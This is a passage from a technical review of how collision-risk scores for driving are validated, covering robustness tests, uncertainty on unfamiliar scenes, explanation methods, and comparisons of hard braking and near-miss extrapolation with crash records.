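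Higher speed can also lower risk. In *Assessing and Explaining Collision Risk in Dynamic Environments for Autonomous Driving Safety*, Nahata, Omeiza and colleagues (2021) raised another car's speed from below 5.2 m/s to 7 m/s, and their model's risk estimate fell from 0.49 to 0.26 because the other car was ahead and moved further away. Testers should therefore vary the closing speed, not just one car's speed, and check that the two road users remain on a collision course.

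The changed scene must also be one that could occur where the model is used. Mirroring an image is a fair test for lane keeping, but in a dashcam clip it puts oncoming traffic on the wrong side of the road, so a change in the risk score may be justified. If a model uses the preceding 2.5 seconds of motion, changing only the present speed creates a jump in speed that no car could make.

Passing a test in which the risk must not fall proves little by itself, because a program that always returns 0.5 would pass every such test. Testers should therefore record how much the score rises as well as how often it falls.

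Ayerdi and colleagues also ran their tests while the car was driving. Their monitor warns that the network may be unreliable if the steering angles for the original and changed images differ too much. On a small physical car, it detected up to 65% of external problems, such as fog, and all internal ones, such as networks trained on mislabelled data. The same method could flag when a risk score shouldn't be trusted, though this is untested.

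### Recognising an unfamiliar scene

A calibrated score can still fail on a scene unlike its training data. This is hard to detect with an ordinary classifier, because its probabilities must add up to 100% across the classes it was trained on. A classifier trained only on cars, vans and buses may give a horse a 95% probability of being a van.

*Random-Set Graph Neural Networks* (Woodley, Tolloso and colleagues, 2026) lets a network assign probability to sets of classes as well as to single classes. Suppose it assigns 0.5 to "car", 0.3 to "car or van" and 0.2 to "car, van or bus". The probability of "car" is then between 0.5 and 1. The width of this range, 0.5, indicates how much uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. To get ordinary probabilities, the method divides each set's probability equally among its classes, which gives about 0.72 for car, 0.22 for van and 0.07 for bus. The entropy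 of these probabilities, which is higher when they are more evenly spread, is a second measure of uncertainty.

The network classifies road users in scene graphs but doesn't estimate collision risk. Woodley and colleagues left two classes of road user out of training, then checked whether the network was less certain about them than about familiar ones. They did this with ROAD, a set of annotated driving videos, and with nuScenes. In another test, they trained the network on ROAD and treated everything in nuScenes as unfamiliar. The table gives the areas under the ROC curve, where random guessing would give 0.5.

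| Test | Ordinary network, entropy | Random sets, entropy | Random sets, width |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAD, two classes left out | 0.425 | 0.662 | 0.342 |
| nuScenes, two classes left out | 0.463 | 0.500 | 0.521 |
| Trained on ROAD, tested on nuScenes | 0.001 | 0.053 | 0.083 |

Only the entropy result on ROAD, 0.662, is clearly better than guessing, and it is too low for a safety check. On nuScenes, the method does no better than chance. In the last test, the uncertainty measures almost always show higher certainty about unfamiliar objects than about familiar ones, the reverse of what they should show. Woodley and colleagues describe this as partial robustness, but a car that used these measures would rely on its classifier most for unfamiliar objects, where that reliance is least justified. Part of the cause may be technical, since the ROAD graphs describe each object with 37 numbers and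 the nuScenes graphs use ten.

The width measure should be larger for unfamiliar classes, but on ROAD it averages 0.017 for them and 0.094 for familiar ones. On nuScenes, it averages about 2.06, although a range between two probabilities can't be wider than 1. This may be because the training discourages invalid probabilities but doesn't prevent them.

In the ROAD test with two classes left out, calibration on familiar classes improved somewhat. The expected calibration error fell from 0.178 to 0.132, with almost the same accuracy. But when the network trained on all ten classes, its error was 0.157, higher than the ordinary network's 0.122.

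REDOUBT, the planner check described earlier, did better at recognising rare types of scenario, but it was tested only within one dataset. Flagging unfamiliar scenes is useful for a collision-risk score if the score's errors are concentrated in those scenes, because the vehicle can then ignore the score there and fall back on a physical formula or a lower speed. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* describes how such tests can mislead. If 1% of scenes are dangerous and the developer accepts an error rate of 1%, a program that calls every scene safe meets the target without flagging anything.

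### What explanations can show

Developers also want to know whether a score depends on the right things. Nahata and colleagues at Oxford built an early risk model with this in mind, using recordings from Lyft's automated cars. They had no crashes to learn from, so they labelled each road user by its distance from the ego vehicle 1, 3 or 5 seconds later. The label is high at close range and becomes small by about 10 m.

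Nahata and colleagues compared single decision trees, whose rules a person can read, with random forests, which combine many trees. For risk one second ahead, the forest explained 92% of the variation in the labels and the single tree 51%. At five seconds, the figures were 75% and 37%. To explain a forest's prediction, they used the one tree whose output was closest to the median, so the explanation leaves out the rules of all the other trees.

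The method produces two kinds of explanation. One lists the conditions that led to the prediction, and the other gives a small change that would have lowered the risk. In the example with a risk of 0.49, the conditions include an ego vehicle speed below 0.0001 m/s, which means the ego vehicle was standing still, and the other car was ahead of it. The model therefore assigns high risk to closeness alone, a direct result of the labels. Finding such faults is probably the best use of these explanations. The suggested change, that the other car drive faster, does not help the ego vehicle's planner.

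Nahata and colleagues also used Shapley values, which measure how much a feature changes the prediction, averaged over all combinations of the other features. Like GSSM's attributions, these values describe how the model makes its predictions, not what causes risk on the road. They would be more convincing if separately trained copies of a model ranked the features in the same order.

Models that perform about equally well can disagree about which input features matter. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, trained many models on the same nuScenes scenes to identify which road user had caused the ego vehicle's action. They kept 100 tree-based models and 32 graph neural networks, all within 5% of the best performance of their type. They then used Shapley values to rank the 42 or 45 input features for each model and measured agreement between the rankings with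 Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). The average was 0.32 for the tree-based models and 0.07 for the graph networks. When they counted only correct predictions, it rose to 0.40 and 0.14.

The tree-based models largely agreed on the few most important features, so their disagreement is less serious than it appears from these figures. Many of the 42 ranked features hardly matter, and their order may be close to random. The graph networks agreed much less, even on the highest-ranked features. Spieker and colleagues studied the causes of actions, not collision risk, but risk models that use similar scene graphs could easily have the same problem.

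Dashcam video models show a similar pattern. *Beyond the Beep* tests whether the point of highest attention in a frame falls inside a box that people drew around the hazard. It did in 52.4% of clips for the large model and 72.1% for the smaller one, compared with 11.5% for a random point, although the two models were almost equally accurate. Either the large model often relies on cues outside the box, or its attention is a poor guide to what determines the score. Covering the hazard in the video and checking whether the score falls would help distinguish between these explanations.

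## Whether high scores and near-misses track actual crash rates

A reliability diagram checks a score scene by scene, but researchers can also test the score across whole populations of roads, drivers or fleets. If high scores mean a greater chance of collision, those with more high scores should have more crashes. This test can use existing crash records, and nobody has to decide which moment of a drive was dangerous.

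But counting over many moments doesn't remove the problem of false alarms. On a road where 100 of a million samples are dangerous, the alarm in the earlier example, with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, goes off 50,085 times. On a road with 200 dangerous samples, it goes off 50,170 times, only 0.2% more, although that road is twice as dangerous. If sharp bends on the first road raised its false positive rate to 5.1%, it would have 51,085 alarms and appear more dangerous than the second.

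### Predicting the number or only the order

The absolute test is whether a measure predicts how many crashes will happen. Chance makes this hard to judge at a single site. Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026), in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts*, calculate that three recorded crashes in three years are compatible with a true rate from 0.21 to 2.92 a year, so two predictions that differ by a factor of 13 could both be consistent with the record. Police reports also miss 30% to 40% of minor crashes, according to *Simulating the Unseen* (Li, Cao and colleagues), so a perfect prediction of all minor crashes would exceed the recorded number by 43% to 67%.

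In the relative test, a measure only has to put sites or conditions in the right order. Missing crash records matter less in this test, as long as the police miss about the same share everywhere. Johnsson, Laureshyn and D'Agostino (2021), in *A relative approach to the validation of surrogate measures of safety*, used no crash records from the sites they observed. They took the correct order from published road safety research and checked whether each measure agreed with it.

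Johnsson and colleagues' case study covered encounters between motor vehicles and vulnerable road users, mainly cyclists, at six signalised junctions in Denmark and the Netherlands. Results for the lowest time-to-collision (TTC) in each encounter agreed with the literature, but results for post-encroachment time did not. With only six junctions, some of the agreement could be chance, and any one junction may differ from the average in the literature. Both measures also correlated strongly with exposure, the number of opportunities for a conflict. Ranking junctions by their number of close encounters may therefore partly rank them by how busy they are.

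A report by the U.S. Department of Transportation sets an easier standard for traffic simulations, one that doesn't require crash data. Simulated measures should rank junction designs in the same order as conflicts observed on real roads do.

### Hard braking and ten years of crashes

The largest comparison with crash records uses hard braking, a much simpler signal than a learned score. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues at Google and several universities, 2026) compares hard braking with police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,500 in Virginia. The records cover ten years and contain about 1.7 million crashes on these segments.

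Cars connected to Google's Android Auto supplied the braking data while navigating. A hard-braking event is any moment when deceleration passes a fixed threshold, which the paper doesn't state. The team divided the number of events on each road segment by the distance the cars drove there. About 18 times as many segments had a hard-braking event as had a reported crash.

Busy and long segments have more crashes even if they are no more dangerous per kilometre. The model therefore sets the expected number of crashes on segment s to

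V_s × L_s × m × exp(β₀ + β₁X₁ + β₂X₂ + …),

where V_s is the traffic volume, L_s the length and m the number of years. The X terms describe the segment, including its hard-braking rate, and each β measures the effect of one of them. The actual counts follow a negative binomial distribution, which allows them to vary more than pure chance would.

The table gives the main coefficients, with standard errors in brackets. The model also controls for how much the segment turns. The abstract lists slope and speed profile as controls, but neither appears among the published coefficients.

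| Characteristic | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hard-braking rate | 0.23 (0.02) | 0.02 (0.007) |
| Segment contains a ramp | 0.52 (0.05) | 1.24 (0.02) |
| Number of lanes | 0.35 (0.02) | 0.04 (0.005) |
| Changes in the number of lanes | 0.07 (0.01) | −0.09 (0.007) |
| Local road, compared with a motorway | 1.22 (0.035) | 0.35 (0.02) |
| Arterial road, compared with a motorway | 1.41 (0.03) | 0.35 (0.02) |
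| Other highway, compared with a motorway | 1.08 (0.03) | 0.24 (0.02) |

Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and this is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the effect is less clear because the predictor is a logarithm and the paper omits its base. If it is the natural logarithm, doubling the hard-braking rate is associated with a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia and 1.4% higher in California. The presence of a ramp is associated with a crash rate 1.7 times as high in Virginia and 3.5 times as high in California.

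Li, Shahane and colleagues call the relationship "strong and direct", which may be true in Virginia, but in California the effect is tiny and reaches statistical significance because the sample is so large. The team's graphs show crash rates rising steadily across ten groups of segments sorted by hard braking, but averaging thousands of segments in each group hides how much individual segments differ. The paper doesn't report how much the braking data improve predictions for segments left out of the fitting, which would be a better guide than the grouped averages.

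The same difficulty arises in one of the team's examples, a site near the junction of two freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area where traffic enters and leaves within about 100 m. The site had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for California freeways. If the logarithm in the California model is natural, a 70-fold increase in hard braking accounts for a crash rate only 9% higher, and the ramps account for far more.

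The number of hard-braking events per crash also depends on the type of road. Based on average rates, there are about 4,000 events per crash on California's local roads and about 600 on its motorways. Using the local-road ratio to estimate motorway crashes would therefore underestimate them by a factor of more than six.

The braking data come from recent months and the crashes from earlier years, so comparing them can capture only lasting conditions, such as road layout and local driving habits. The model is also based on the assumption that crashes rise in proportion to traffic, and congestion is not among the listed controls. Queues cause both hard braking and rear-end crashes, so part of the relationship may reflect congestion. This matters little to an engineer looking for dangerous roads, but it matters more for a collision-risk score, because a road can have many crashes and many hard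 stops even if the stops seldom come close to a crash.

### Extending the curve to a collision

A correlation between near-misses and crashes isn't enough to calculate the number of crashes. According to the Swedish manual for conflict observers, quoted in *From traffic conflict simulation to traffic crash simulation* (2018), that calculation is possible in theory if one knows how the frequency of events falls as their severity rises. Extreme value theory, which GSSM uses to score single moments, provides a formula for this relationship.

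Anis, Zhou and Lord (2025), in *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR*, applied it to Biscayne Boulevard in Miami. They used 11-second recordings made by automated test cars and divided the road into 10 junctions and 18 one-way segments. For each encounter between two vehicles, they kept only the lowest two-dimensional TTC. They reversed its sign so that higher values mean more danger, with −2 meaning 2 seconds from collision and 0 meaning contact.

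The theory says that extremes of this kind tend to follow the distribution

G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}.

Here μ sets the distribution's location, σ sets its spread, and ξ sets how quickly the dangerous tail thins out. The probability of a crash is 1 − G(0), the share of the distribution at or beyond contact. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at μ − σ/ξ, and the model assigns zero probability to anything beyond that point.

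In the simpler of the two models for vehicles meeting at junctions, μ is −1.87, σ is about 0.565 and ξ is −0.305, with all other influences at their baseline. The tail stops at −0.02, just short of contact, so the crash probability is zero. But the 95% interval for ξ runs from −0.413 to −0.208. With μ and σ held fixed, the lower end implies that no encounter can come closer than half a second, while the upper end gives a crash probability of 0.37%, or one crash in about 270 encounters. The uncertainty in ξ alone therefore allows anything from no crashes to an implausibly high crash rate.

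Anis and colleagues prefer a second model, in which some effects differ between junctions. It fits better, but its interval for ξ is wider, from −1.309 to −0.314. It also gives a crash probability of zero for the baseline encounter, so the predicted crashes must come from more extreme encounters. If relative speed is measured in standard deviations, as the size of the coefficients suggests, the model gives an encounter two standard deviations faster than average a crash probability of about 6%, which is far too high to take literally. Anis and colleagues warn that their result is a measure of "crash-prone extreme conflict risk" and doesn't predict observed crashes.

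The team couldn't compare the model with crashes because the available records didn't give precise enough crash locations. Instead, they held back 30% of the encounters and checked whether the model could identify the severe ones. For encounters between vehicles, the AUC was 0.89 on segments and 0.82 at junctions. For near-misses with kerbs and medians, it was 0.79 and 0.75.

These results are less impressive than they look, because the model's inputs include the relative speed and distance at the most dangerous moment. TTC is calculated from much the same information, so the model is partly reproducing a calculation from its inputs. The model also predicted too many of the most severe near-misses and too few of the milder ones. Its error grows with severity, which is a bad sign because the method is meant to extrapolate beyond the most severe near-misses.

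### Two attempts to match recorded crashes

Liu, Prato and Markkula simulated traffic at five signalised junctions in Leeds, extrapolated from the simulated conflicts to crashes, and compared the results with crash counts. The simulations covered five separate hours of rush-hour traffic at each junction and used a driver model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic in 19 countries. The table gives crashes per year at four of the junctions, labelled as in the paper.

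| Junction | Recorded (95% interval) | Five hours fitted separately, then averaged | Five hours fitted together | Simulated crashes counted directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | 1 (0.21–2.92) | 1.79 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 0.67 (0.08–2.41) | 0.24 | 0.00 | 1,752 |
| d | 2.67 (1.15–5.25) | 4.25 | 2.11 | 47,304 |
| e | 0.33 (0.01–1.86) | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0 |

With the hours fitted separately, the predictions for all five junctions fell within the intervals, even though the method used no crash data or local driving data. A conventional rule-based driver model with standard settings gave only zero or invalid predictions, although earlier studies had used it successfully after adjusting it to local traffic.

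However, the intervals are so wide that a guess of 1.2 crashes a year at every junction would also fall within all five. That guess would be off by an average of 0.65 crashes a year, compared with 0.61 for the simulation. The simulation also identified junction d as the most dangerous, which is better evidence because a constant guess can't distinguish between junctions. The method treats all 8,760 hours of the year as rush hour, which should make its predictions too high.

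Fitting the same five hours together changed the prediction for junction b from 1.79 to 0.01. The average error fell slightly, to 0.56, but only three of the five predictions were within the intervals. Because grouping the same data differently can change an estimate by a factor of more than 100, such estimates are a weak basis for an absolute claim.

Counting simulated crashes directly worked worst. One crash in five simulated hours corresponds to 1,752 a year, so the method can't produce an annual estimate between zero and 1,752. At junction d, the simulation must have produced about 27 crashes in five hours. The simulated drivers were trained on data with few or no crashes, and Liu, Prato and Markkula conclude that such models can reproduce conflicts but not yet crashes.

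*Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections* (Anowar, Haque and colleagues, 2025) reports more discouraging results from Dhaka. The researchers filmed nine junctions for two hours each and measured post-encroachment times between vehicles and pedestrians. Police had recorded 36 daytime pedestrian crashes at these junctions in five years, while seven versions of the model predicted 0, 26, 41, 79, 137, 566 and 698 crashes.

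The version that predicted 41 crashes fitted the near-misses best, but the version that predicted 566 fitted them almost as well (7,062 against 7,064, where lower is better). A model's fit to near-misses is therefore a poor guide to whether it predicts the right number of crashes.

Even the figure of 41 depends largely on a correction that reduced the prediction by a factor of nearly 10,000. With the standard formula, the same version predicted 388,392 crashes, or about 24 a day at each junction. The team reasoned that pedestrians in Dhaka routinely accept small gaps, so they subtracted the average risk plus 1.45 standard deviations and counted only what remained. The reasoning is plausible, but the paper gives no independent basis for the value 1.45 and advises other users to adjust it to their own sites.

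The Dhaka data also allow a rough test of whether junctions with more conflicts have more crashes. The junction with the most crashes (eight) had 8,662 conflicts in two hours, while the one with the most conflicts (29,744) had four crashes. Across all nine junctions, the rank correlation between conflicts and crashes is only about 0.2. But eight of the junctions had between two and four crashes, and the nine counts vary no more than they would by chance if all the junctions were equally dangerous. The crash ranking is therefore mostly noise, and even a perfect measure of risk could fail to match it.

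### Good for ranking, poor for counting?

Li, Cao and colleagues have doubts about absolute risk partly because the correlation between surrogate counts and crash counts changes with the context, the chosen threshold and the study design. They add that extreme value theory doesn't solve this, because its assumptions about the shape of the tail are hard to verify. The Miami study's three authors also co-wrote this critique.

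The Leeds result is the best defence of extrapolation because it shows that the method can give figures of the right size without local crash data. Defenders can also argue that much of the variation comes from poor measurement, such as formulas that mishandle turning vehicles, and will shrink as the measures improve. The Miami study tried to improve them by using detailed vehicle outlines. But better geometry doesn't determine ξ, and in both Leeds and Dhaka the predicted number depended heavily on choices that researchers couldn't settle from the near-miss data.

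The critics have the stronger case on absolute risk, but their confidence in ranking needs some qualification. Li, Cao and colleagues mean ranking by severity, which doesn't guarantee that roads are ranked correctly. Post-encroachment time failed the relative test at the Danish and Dutch junctions, and hard braking adds very little to the California model.

As a remedy, they propose generating crashes and near-crashes that didn't happen but could have. The simulated crashes in Leeds show that this approach still needs a lot of work. They also propose checking whether the places a surrogate marks as dangerous match known crash hotspots. This is a relative test, and it could be applied to learned scores now.

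### No crash counts yet for learned scores

No published study of the learned scene scores described in the earlier sections reports whether roads, drivers or fleets with higher scores later had more crashes. The studies of GSSM, RiskMonitor, PORA, the Nexar models and the network trained on pairs of moments test the scores on single events, recorded clips or simulated drives. Companies may have compared scores with later crash rates privately, but no such results have been published for these scores, either for human drivers or for automated fleets.

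The test could use a fleet of 10,000 cars. If each travelled 20,000 km a year, they would have about 260 crashes a year at the American rate of about 1.3 per million kilometres. Suppose a developer scored every car's driving for one year and split the fleet into halves with higher and lower scores. If the higher-scoring half crashed 50% more often in the following year, it would have about 156 crashes and the other half 104. Chance alone would rarely produce a difference that large.

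The developer would also have to control for distance driven, road type and traffic, or the score might only identify people who drive in cities. The most useful comparison would be with hard braking, which is easy to record. A learned score that predicted later crashes no better than a count of hard stops would be hard to justify for this purpose, although it might still give earlier warnings.

### From human drivers to automated ones

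Near-miss measures are attractive for automated vehicles because the fleets are small. Li, Shahane and colleagues cite an estimate that confirming the safety of automated driving from crashes alone would take decades of data. They also cite two conditions for using near-crashes in place of crashes: the two must have similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. Both conditions could hold for human drivers but not for automated vehicles.

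Human crashes often involve a driver who reacts late. Reacting late also causes hard braking when the driver manages to avoid a crash, so hard braking and crashes tend to be correlated. An automated vehicle may brake hard for an object that isn't there, which involves no danger except the risk of being hit from behind. It may also fail to detect a real object. It then doesn't brake, and if its risk score depends on the same perception, as RiskMonitor's does, the score won't be high either. If the vehicle misses the object by centimetres, its own data contains no trace of the near-miss.

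Bärgman and Zhao point out in *Challenges and Recommendations Using Surrogates for Safety Impact Assessment* that a system may avoid near-crashes and severe crashes at different rates, and that one can fall while the other rises. In an invented example, human drivers have 1,000 near-crashes and 10 severe crashes over some distance. Over the same distance, an automated system has only 500 near-crashes because it reacts quickly, but 15 severe crashes because it fails to detect some objects. The human ratio of 100 near-crashes to each severe crash would predict only 5 severe crashes for the system. The relative test also fails, because the system has fewer near-crashes than the human drivers but more severe crashes.

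GSSM can err in the other direction, as with the quick-reacting follower described earlier. Developers would therefore have to measure the relation between scores and crashes separately for each automated fleet and check it again after major software updates, because an update can quickly change how every vehicle in a fleet drives. A population of human drivers changes slowly enough for ten years of crash records to remain useful.
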